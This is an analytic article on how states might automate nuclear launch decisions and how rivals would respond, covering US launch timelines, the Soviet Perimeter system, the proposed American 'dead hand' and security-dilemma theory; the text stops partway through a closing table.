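# How rival states would respond to an AI in command of nuclear weapons: arms racing, counter-systems and plans to strike first

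## What nuclear command is, and what a machine could be given to decide

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. As far as outsiders can tell, a launch in any of them still requires a person's decision. Computers have been part of the warning systems that inform this decision since the 1950s, and recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the question of whether a state might hand over the decision itself, and what its rivals would do. They might copy the system, look for ways to defeat it, prepare their own forces to launch faster, or attack before it came into service. There is no public evidence that any state has handed over the decision, so predictions of how rivals would respond have to rest on theory, Cold War precedents, experiments and what governments are doing now.

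Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and communication links a state uses to decide on and order nuclear use. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list five functions of American NC3: monitoring the situation, supporting planning, bringing decision-makers together, carrying their orders to the forces, and keeping weapons and crews ready. Engineers added to it over decades without an overall design, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. American NC3 is by far the best documented, and other states' NC3 may differ from it considerably.

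### From warning to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a detailed public timetable. Blair, a former missile launch officer, assumed an attack by Russian intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and counted the minutes from their launch.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning | An infra-red satellite detects the hot plume and sends the data to several command centres at once |
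| By 4 | Assessment | Early-warning crews must report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat to North America |
| 4 to 9 | Notification | At medium or high confidence, staff alert the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | Briefing | The head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces, sets out the options and recommends one |
| 10 to 17 | Decision | The president deliberates; between minutes 10 and 15 ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
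| 17 to 17.5 | Authentication | The Pentagon war room challenges the president to prove his or her identity with the "Gold Codes" |
| 18 to 20 | Launch order | The war room sends the order to submarines, missile crews and bombers |
| 20 to 22 | Execution | Missile crews check the order, unlock the chosen missiles and send the launch signal |
| 22 to 27 | Launch | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Impact | The first Russian warheads land |

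The president has about seven minutes to decide, and radar confirmation arrives during that time. Satellites detect heat and radars detect objects, so a fault in one kind of sensor should not show up in the other. The president proves his or her identity to the Pentagon, and the crews then check the order against codes they hold. The order is about half the length of a tweet and contains the codes that unlock the missiles. According to NTI, a non-proliferation group, nobody can cancel it afterwards if the alarm turns out to be false. These precautions have failed during exercises. Blair knew of one in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

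Other authors divide the half hour slightly differently. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, allows two minutes to launch ICBMs and twelve to launch submarine missiles, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything before launch. An article in War on the Rocks puts the launch sequence at a minimum of five minutes and the remaining time at 25. They probably count different steps as part of the launch, since Blair's figures are two minutes for the crews and five more for the salvo.

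A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast would leave far less time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) says that it might arrive in half the time of one fired from Russia. The primer also cites analysts who give the president under ten minutes to absorb the information and decide, if the aim is to retaliate before the attack degrades US weapons or the command system. Blair timed only the longer flight, but his figures allow a rough estimate for the shorter one. Everything up to the end of the briefing takes ten minutes, and everything from authentication to the launch signal takes five. Together these steps would use up all fifteen minutes of the flight, leaving the president no time to think and the US missiles still in their silos. In a tense crisis, staff could save some minutes by keeping the president on the line. That would not help against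 a stealthy cruise missile launched offshore, which Blair expected the sensors to miss for its entire flight.

Between neighbours, the time to decide can shrink to seconds. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*). This is one official's claim, but if it is even roughly right, there would be no time for American-style consultation.

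### Surviving the first blow

The hurry comes from the logic of deterrence. A state deters nuclear attack by having a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing such an attack. Silos cannot move, so an enemy can aim at them. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, and in Blair's timetable they start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already landed on the United States. The United States therefore has to launch early only if it wants to use the missiles in its silos, since it can still retaliate from submarines later, provided that an order gets through to them.

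That proviso matters because an attacker may target the command system instead of the weapons. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill the leadership or cut its communications before it can order retaliation. The United States has guarded against this mainly with backups. Cortino and Murphy describe mobile and airborne backups for the Pentagon war room and STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska, including aircraft that can pass launch orders to the forces. In 1961 engineers developed a rocket that would broadcast launch codes from above if the leadership could no longer transmit them.

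A government that does not trust its backups may decide to fire sooner. Under launch on warning, a state launches when its sensors detect an incoming attack, before the attack lands. The idea is nearly as old as the ICBM. According to records collected by the National Security Archive, Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, raised the possibility in 1959 of firing American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them, and the first ballistic-missile radars made this roughly feasible by giving about fifteen minutes' notice. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, excerpted by the National Security Archive (2019), called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. The United States adopted launch on warning in 1979 and keeps the option today.

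US officials usually use the term "launch under attack", arguing that several independent sensors must detect an attack first. Su and colleagues find the term misleading because the missiles would still launch before any enemy warhead exploded. They also quote a retired Chinese missile-force officer, Yang Chengjun, who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before the enemy's weapons land. US officials claim that China may be moving to launch on warning, citing its new silos.

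Fear of decapitation also gives leaders a reason to pass authority to lower ranks. Pre-delegation means that the leader authorises certain officers in advance to order nuclear use under stated conditions, for instance when the capital has been destroyed and nobody in the line of succession answers. Retaliation then no longer depends on one person surviving. However, more people can start a nuclear war, and they may have to judge from a bunker, with poor information, whether the conditions hold.

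American planners call this tension "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without presidential authority. Nearly every measure that helps meet one requirement makes the other harder to meet. For example, sending crews the unlock codes only with the launch order guards against a rogue launch, but it also prevents a crew that is cut off from the order from firing. Pre-delegation relaxes the "never" requirement to make the "always" more certain. Giving a machine launch authority would do the same. The machine would not hesitate and could not be bribed, but it would carry out a mistaken retaliation as readily as a correct one.

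### Three degrees of machine involvement

"AI in nuclear command" can mean anything from a program that schedules missile maintenance to one that starts a war. How rivals respond depends on how much of the launch decision the machine takes over.

In decision support, people make the decisions using information from software, which may fuse sensor data, estimate where missiles will land, or rank options. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI* that a program might flag targets that matter little for the president's political aim or that earlier strikes have already destroyed. Advocates hope such tools will give leaders more time. Experts at a workshop that contributed to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) were less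 sure, and some feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict.

In semi-automatic retaliation, the machine has a narrower but weightier job. It detects an attack and passes launch authority to duty officers, who still decide whether to launch. The Soviet Perimeter system is the best-known example. A false detection would give launch authority to officers who should not have it at that moment, though they could still refuse to fire.

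An automated launch system, once switched on, can order nuclear use without a further human decision. The person who switched it on and set the conditions under which it fires may have done so weeks before, without knowing what the sensors would later report. Nobody checks the sensor data before the order goes out.

The degrees concern the order to use nuclear weapons, but machines could take over much of the work further down the chain without changing who gives that order. Vaddi imagined a president approving a whole war plan, with autonomous weapons already in the region then choosing and striking the targets. He added that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now. His fellow guest Chris McGuire, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, insisted that a human make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he thought, AI might well make further decisions,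 possibly including launches. Even so, he said he would probably be comfortable, for the foreseeable future, with a second firm rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems.

The boundary between decision support and automated launch is hard to apply in practice. Suppose that software assesses the warning data, concludes that an attack is under way, prepares a single retaliatory option, and gives the leader three minutes to approve it. How to classify this system depends first on what happens if the leader does nothing. If the launch goes ahead anyway, it is an automated launch system, and the leader has only a veto. If the launch requires the leader's approval, the system counts as decision support, because a human still decides whether the warning leads to a launch order.

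In the three-minute case, the leader would have poor decision support, because the software that reports the attack also writes the response and there is no second opinion. The American president is arguably not much better off today, with seven minutes, a recommendation from one officer, and advisers who, on Blair's account, sometimes fail to join the call and otherwise listen passively unless asked. But that president hears several options and can wait a few minutes for the radars to confirm what the satellites saw. Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, makes things worse, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects it to be strongest under time pressure and extreme stress. If leaders in drills approved every option put to them, including options based on deliberately false warnings, the machine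 would in effect be deciding.

Legal wording does not settle the matter. An American statute for 2025 refers to "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, and pressing a button is a positive human action. A rival government would find it even harder to tell the cases apart, because it cannot see what the software does when the leader is silent or how often leaders refuse.

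### What is known about AI in each country's NC3

Specialists disagree about even the American case. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported that the United States already used AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, for example to fuse data from different command centres for early warning. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AI. The Federation's example is "classic" AI, programs that follow rules written by people, while many writers now use "AI" only for systems that learn from data. But the Federation's background paper also says that the US military has for years used narrow AI tools for signals intelligence and early warning, both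 inside and outside the NC3 process. Shanahan's claim therefore looks too strong for early warning, though it may well hold for the decision itself. Public reporting does not make clear whether generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, has entered the American system.

Official statements suggest that AI will be used more in support roles. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a symposium in summer 2026 that integrating AI and autonomous systems was among the Pentagon's current tasks, Salem reported in *STRATCOM*. Correll listed the modernisation of NC3 separately, so his remark does not establish that the AI is going into NC3. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military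 AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although work continued on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. Old equipment also slows adoption, because much of the American system is not modern enough to run current AI.

There is less public information about China. Su and colleagues describe an increasingly capable network of early-warning satellites and radars, whose data probably flow to joint theatre command posts, but they say that observers have not yet directly associated AI with these efforts. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that China was moving towards an "intelligent" style of warfare under more centralised command, but conceded that they had little public information to go on. China has agreed in a joint statement with the United States that humans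 should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this declared policy does not reveal what software it uses.

Russia inherited Perimeter, and McGuire called Russia the only country with an automated decision system. He was speaking loosely on a podcast, and Perimeter is not an automated launch system, because it leaves the last act to duty officers. On newer AI, Su and colleagues rely on Western studies of debate among Russian experts. Those studies find broad agreement that people should stay at the centre of nuclear decisions, but the debate is weak evidence of what the armed forces have installed.

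So no state is publicly known to have reached the third degree. But the public evidence is limited, because satellite photographs can reveal a new missile field but not new software in a command bunker, and a government that had automated its launch orders might keep quiet about it. Intelligence services surely know more than outside researchers, but they have a similar problem. Experts at the Federation's workshop worried that states would assume the worst and conclude that an adversary had already connected its early-warning sensors to automated launch.

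## Why a state would automate its nuclear launch

Leaders guard the decision to use nuclear weapons closely, so a state would need a strong reason to hand it to an automated launch system. The usual reason comes from the logic of deterrence:

1. A nuclear threat deters an enemy only if the enemy expects retaliation to follow an attack.
2. A surprise attack might kill the leaders who have to order the retaliation, or leave them too little time to decide.
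3. A machine could survive the attack, or act in the time that remained.
4. So a state that lets a machine order the retaliation deters attack better than one that depends on its leaders.

A state can deter an attack without making retaliation certain. If *G* is what an attacker stands to gain from a successful strike, *L* what it would lose to retaliation, and *p* the chance that retaliation comes, the attacker does best to hold back whenever *pL* is larger than *G*. In nuclear war *L* is enormous. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, said in a 1992 interview that Soviet planners thought destroying 40 to 45 per cent of American GDP would count as unacceptable damage. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded collection. If a successful strike were worth 5 per cent of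 the attacker's GDP, a one-in-eight chance of losing 40 per cent would cancel the gain. GDP is a crude measure and leaders do not calculate like this, but the example shows where automation could help. Raising the chance of retaliation from 5 to 50 per cent might prevent a war, but raising it from 80 to 99 per cent would make no difference in this example, because the attacker would already do best to hold back.

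The second premise combines two problems, the risk that the leaders die and the risk that they run out of time. A state can address the first by naming successors or pre-delegating authority to officers, and the second by relying on submarines, which do not have to launch early. The premise is a reason to use a machine rather than more officers and submarines only if the state doubts that they would survive or that the officers would obey.

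Whether a machine could handle a nuclear launch depends on what triggers it. If it waits for nuclear explosions on home soil, it must survive them, as must some of the weapons and a way to send them the launch order, but it does not have to be fast. A machine that reacts to early warning does have to be fast, and a false alarm could start a war because it would launch before anything had exploded.

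The conclusion leaves out the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose a leader in a crisis puts the chance of an enemy attack at 2 per cent, and an automated system would halve it. If a mistaken launch is about as bad as an enemy attack, the system is worth switching on only if its own chance of firing in error during the crisis is below 1 per cent. It is hard to see how anyone could establish this. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones. Horowitz also recalls the false alarm of 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated an American attack and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction.

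### What Perimeter was for

The Soviet Union came closest to putting the argument into practice. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, grew out of a fear of decapitation. Korobushin, who had been in charge of the rocket forces' control systems, said in an interview that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. He cited new American missiles, missiles with several warheads each, and airborne command posts that could order a launch. He also agreed that Presidential Directive 59, a White House statement of nuclear strategy, had affected opinion in the General Staff. Published accounts of the directive suggested that the United States would target Soviet leaders and their command systems early in a war. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee official who joined the interview, said that the Pershing II missiles the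 United States stationed in Europe could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

An attacker could also target the equipment. In *Cold War Interviews*, from the same collection, General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, described how the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear air bursts might disable electronic control systems.

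Soviet insiders disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could retaliate in time. According to Korobushin, satellites would detect a missile attack about 30 minutes before impact and radars would confirm it at about 14 minutes. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, so the leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that the best-informed leaders did not believe that the missiles, launchers and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a specialist website, also doubts that the Soviet Union could retaliate in time, arguing that it could not count on detecting an attack with two types of sensor, as the Americans could. The more pessimistic view better explains why the Soviet Union built Perimeter, since a state that is sure of launching in time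 has less need of a system for retaliating after its leaders are dead.

Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, said the system had a second purpose, which was to make a hasty launch on a false alarm less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, quoted by Nicholas Thompson in *Wired*, said that it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". This is the best argument for a machine that waits for explosions before retaliating, but it holds only if the leader trusts the machine and expects enough missiles to survive.

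Soviet secrecy fits Yarynich's explanation, because a hidden system can reassure its owners but cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. American officials seem to have learned of Perimeter at some point. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, write that the United States then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If so, Perimeter changed a rival's behaviour, but they do not say when this happened or how they know that Perimeter was the cause.

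### How Perimeter worked

The fullest description comes from Yarynich, through Thompson's article:

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it lies half dormant.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors indicate an explosion, the system checks whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still work. If they do, and a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour passes with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down, because someone who can order retaliation is presumably alive.
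4. If the links are dead, the system passes launch authority to the duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the officers decide to retaliate, they launch command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

The command rockets were the most conventional part, since the United States had a similar radio rocket. Soviet engineers began work on theirs in 1974, adapted it from an existing ICBM and flew it seven times between 1979 and 1986, with one partial failure. The system entered service in January 1985. Korobushin said the rockets' silos were built to withstand more than twice the blast pressure that ordinary Soviet silos were rated for. The blogger Rijmenants (2010) relays Kataev's account that the leadership could also fire the rockets itself if it detected an attack and had no time for the normal procedure.

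Accounts differ on what the officers in the bunker had to decide. In Yarynich's version, the machine tested the conditions and the officers received authority at the end. In a second-hand account on Daily Kos (2009), the officers went through a checklist themselves: whether the switch was on, whether communications with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. Officers who did the checking might have noticed a faulty sensor, but if the machine did it, they would have had to find their own reasons to doubt it while underground and cut off from their superiors.

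### How automatic it was

The people who should know best contradict one another.

| Witness | Year | What he said about the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | 1992 | Once on, the system would launch all remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button |
| Danilevich | 1992 | Soviet planners considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous |
| Kataev | 1993 | The system was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s; people would switch it on in a crisis and sensors would trigger it |
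| Surikov | 1993 | His team designed the sensor trigger, but the military leadership rejected it |
| Bruce Blair | 1993 | After activation, the system could send the launch order automatically |
| Yarynich | 2009 | Duty officers received launch authority |
| David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand* | 2009 | The Soviets drew up a fully automatic version and dropped it; duty officers would decide |

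Surikov gave the most specific account. He said the director of his institute and Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for military industry, approved his design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted, and the trigger "was never realized". Nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told the same interviewer that an automatic system existed.

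The two accounts can be reconciled if Surikov and Korobushin used "Dead Hand" for different things. Surikov meant a trigger that fired the command rockets straight from sensor readings. The rockets, the bunker and the other sensors could have gone into service without it. Hines placed Akhromeev's rejection after September 1984, and Perimeter entered service in January 1985, so the military may have dropped the automatic step shortly before the rest became operational, though this is only an inference from the two dates. It also doesn't explain Korobushin's claim that nobody had to push a button. However, he made that claim while arguing that American plans to kill the Soviet leadership would have been futile, and he had reason to make the system sound unstoppable. Surikov, as the designer, had no obvious reason to deny that his own work was in use. Neither interview survives as a transcript.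 Hines and colleagues worked from notes, and Kataev was in the room while Korobushin spoke.

Western opinion moved the same way. When Blair published his claim in 1993, The Independent reported that other specialists thought it unlikely but possible. By 2007 Blair himself called the system semi-automatic. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also says that launching the missiles requires further human input. On balance, the evidence therefore suggests that the system is semi-automatic.

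Perimeter probably still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, warned in 2018 that it might become ineffective once the United States withdrew from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. No public evidence shows whether Russia has since changed the duty officers' role.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

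*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) begins its argument with the shrinking time available to respond to an attack. Bombers took hours to reach the United States in the 1950s, and ballistic missiles cut this to half an hour or less. One RAND engineer estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and low-flying stealthy cruise missiles can take routes that avoid radar. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the president might soon be unable to detect an attack, decide how to respond and give an order before the command system was destroyed.

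They considered three other remedies before turning to AI. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for instance by putting ICBMs on roads and railways. It could improve its intelligence and adopt a policy of attacking first when an enemy attack looked imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they too had little time to react and might agree to arms control. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the launch. Unlike Perimeter, it would assess incoming weapons itself. They offered this option tentatively, conceding that AI "is no panacea" and that their main concern was not which remedy the country chose.

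Their follow-up in War on the Rocks five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, was more definite. Soon after taking office, the president would review a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and show the president the choice made earlier for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary, making the system a threat as well as a precaution. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each stage, and a human would step in if they did not. According to the article, this avoids giving AI decision-making authority. But in automatic mode nobody makes a further decision between the sensor data and the launch order, so it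 would be an automated launch system.

Most early reactions were alarmed. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, who favour a cautious use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, wanted a debate about technical advantages and drawbacks. They objected both to critics who just said "that's crazy" and to vague phrases like "automated strategic response system".

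The more serious weakness is that a faster decision does not help against a weapon that nobody detects. Lowther and McGiffin fear stealthy cruise missiles because sensors may miss them. If they do, the machine has nothing to react to until the first explosion, and by then the few minutes it was supposed to save are gone. The country then needs a surviving force and someone with authority to use it, which was the first of Lowther and McGiffin's own alternatives. A fast machine would help mainly when sensors detected the attack clearly but the president had only a few minutes left, as with a missile launched from a submarine near the coast.

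Their safeguard, agreement among several algorithms, is also weaker than the American practice they compare it to, which is to confirm an attack by both satellite and radar. Satellites and radar are physically different sensors, while several algorithms that read the same faulty satellite data could all make the same mistake. Today's sensors do produce plenty of data, as they say, but those data record missile tests, space launches and false alarms, and no large nuclear attack.

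They are more persuasive when they argue that presidents are badly prepared. By their account, presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would have to decide whether to launch without having practised. Rehearsing scenarios in peacetime would address this, whether or not a machine is able to launch the weapons.

### Confidence in retaliation, and how AI might reduce it

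Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it can retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. Automation offers speed and endurance but is somewhat less reliable. A state that already trusts its submarines gains little from it, while one that expects to lose most of its weapons or its leaders in the first hour may accept the risk. By this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States. Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers fits this argument too, since Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional forces and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

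He calls this an empirical question and expects the coming years to help answer it. The Soviet case partly supports him, because fear for its leadership led the Soviet Union to build a system that no other nuclear state is known to have copied. American practice fits his argument less well, because the United States keeps the risky option of launch on warning even though it is confident that its submarines could strike back after an attack. It has, however, kept a person in charge of the decision.

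AI might also lower a state's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Mobile missile launchers survive by moving and submarines by staying hidden. Horowitz describes how drones could watch launchers for long periods while algorithms combined data from many sensors, quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. He draws on *The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, for the claim that this would help an attacker target them. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could report submarines passing through, and machine learning could then help decide where to search next. A state that feared losing these forces might strike first in a crisis, or adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation.

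A state's confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike depends heavily on its hidden forces. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that about 704 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads are on submarine missiles. The worry that an enemy could find the submarines is older than AI. Danilevich said that late Soviet doctrine treated them as the reserve that would guarantee retaliation, but that American listening equipment was better. "You can hear us, but we cannot hear you," he told his interviewer.

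Horowitz nevertheless doubts that AI will soon make these forces vulnerable. To destroy a country's mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once, pass their positions to its weapons, and hit them before they moved. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would travel 20 kilometres during an ICBM's half-hour flight. Even with an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, an attacker would miss five on average and have less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all. It might hope that missile defences would stop missiles fired by the surviving launchers, which is one reason such defences worry its rivals.

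Tracking submarines with underwater drones is difficult mainly for physical reasons. The drones are small, carry little power and communicate poorly through water, and they would have to be quiet enough to avoid detection. Even tracking British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrows, would require so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI. Horowitz has doubts about the threat, but he writes that the risk will grow if AI and these other technologies advance faster than most experts assume.

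These are good reasons to think a disarming strike would probably fail. They are less reassuring about what a frightened government might do, because it would have to judge a rival's secret tracking systems from the outside and could lose confidence in its submarines while they were still safe.

### Whether leaders would give up the decision

Many people find this scenario implausible because they think no leader would surrender the decision to launch. The main reasons, according to Horowitz, are that leaders try not to limit their options in a conflict, because they want to control whether it escalates, and that armed forces want reliable weapons that they fully control. Armed forces also put new systems through strict tests that AI has trouble passing. The American nuclear review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear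 use.

The history mostly supports this view. The Soviet military believed it faced a serious threat of decapitation, had a design for an automatic trigger, and on most accounts turned it down. But on Surikov's account, two senior officials had already approved the design when the chief of staff, a marshal, rejected it on one general's advice, so a different chief of staff might have accepted it.

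Leaders may also not see automation as giving up control. Perimeter stayed off until someone in authority switched it on, and Lowther and McGiffin would leave the switch for their proposed system with the president. A leader who expects to be dead within minutes would compare the machine with officers he may not trust, or with no retaliation at all, rather than with his own judgement. Horowitz thinks this could matter more to autocrats, who fear that soldiers secretly opposed to the regime would disobey a launch order. An algorithm would leave fewer people between the ruler and the missiles. But these rulers also like to keep power in their own hands, which might put them off delegating anything to a machine.

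A Soviet general recalled, according to History News Network, that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when he was asked to press a launch button in an exercise, and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. A leader so frightened of the decision might refuse to let a machine make it, but an adviser who watched him might conclude that he would never retaliate and that the country needed an automatic system that would.

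Leaders probably would not delegate launch decisions to a machine in peacetime, but they might in a crisis. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of the Russian arsenal, notes that virtually any scenario for using strategic weapons begins with a serious international crisis. A leader would be most tempted to switch the system on then, with forces on alert, warning crews under strain and a rival trying to work out whether it was already on.

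## The security dilemma: why a defensive system alarms rivals

A government that switches on an automated launch system in a crisis may want only to survive, but its rivals would still have reason to be alarmed. The usual explanation is the security dilemma. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears attack, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and no group ever feels safe enough to stop gathering power.

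*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Private citizens can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows, but states often cannot. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but whatever Britain intended, the same ships could raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade.

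Nobody has observed the security dilemma with an automated launch system, so the argument about launch software is an inference from other kinds of arms. Jervis drew his cases from navies, railways, fortresses and missiles. Anna Miskelley, a graduate student, applied the idea directly to nuclear command in American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, predicting that rivals would hurry to match a state that led in AI. Her main evidence is also an analogy, the naval race between Britain and Germany that followed the first dreadnought battleship.

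### Fear, rivalry and aggression

In a security dilemma, two states have compatible aims, and each would be content if it could be sure of the other, but they compete anyway. Jervis called this process the spiral model and contrasted it with a deterrence model, in which one side really is an aggressor and the other has to stop it. Some hostile reactions have nothing to do with a security dilemma. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, for example, and would still do so even if each knew the other's plans perfectly.

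The two models call for opposite policies, because restraint calms a frightened state but encourages a greedy one. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, describes this choice in US policy toward China and Russia. If they are greedy, the standard advice is to build up military advantages and show resolve, but if they are insecure, the same measures may make them more dangerous. A state can also be both greedy and insecure. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared an American strike, while its own army was occupying Afghanistan.

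Leaders have misjudged their rivals' motives in both directions. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they thought needless hostility had caused the First World War. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty that shows the opposite mistake. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Both men were sure their own side meant only to defend itself, so they took any objection as a sign of guilt.

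Rivals would have reason to fear an automated launch system even if they trusted its owner completely, because it could fire by mistake and kill people in a country that had planned no attack. The owner could easily overlook this and reason, as above, that the machine only retaliates, so only an attacker could object to it. The danger fits Jervis's definition of the security dilemma, since a step taken for safety makes others less safe, but reassurance about intentions, the usual remedy for a spiral, would not reduce it.

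Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, draws on work by Andrew Kydd to explain how sensible governments can get into a spiral. When a state buys arms, a rival may think that the buyer possibly felt safe already, and a state that arms when it is already safe may want something other than safety. Glaser rejects a common explanation, that governments assume the worst when they cannot read a rival's motives, because a purchase that reveals nothing about the buyer's motives should not change anyone's opinion of the buyer.

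By this reasoning, an American dead hand would look more suspicious than a North Korean one. North Korea has obvious grounds to fear a decapitation strike. The United States has submarines that could retaliate after almost any attack, so planners in Moscow or Beijing would wonder why it needed the system. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Germany was rearming for defence, Chamberlain similarly replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. His suspicion was correct, but the same reasoning would also cast suspicion on a nervous state that only wanted more protection than its rivals thought it needed.

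### Offence, defence and launch software

According to Jervis, the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether rivals can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. The first variable includes whether a state does better to strike first or to absorb an attack and retaliate.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". No state can repel a large nuclear attack, so its safety rests on deterrence, and Jervis treats a second-strike capability as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. Missile defences for cities count as offensive because a state whose cities were safe could attack without losing them in retaliation. Hardened silos and warning systems count as defensive because they do not make a first strike easier. Jervis combines two variables, whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether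 the two can be told apart, to get four possible worlds, and he describes a nuclear version of each.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell offensive from defensive arms** | Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. Each is tempted to strike first. | Both rely on well-protected land missiles and think limited nuclear war impossible. The dilemma exists but is mild. |
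| **Rivals can tell them apart** | Both rely on submarines, but each can find and sink the other's. Peaceful states can show restraint by not hunting submarines. | Both rely on submarines that nobody can find. This is the safest world. |

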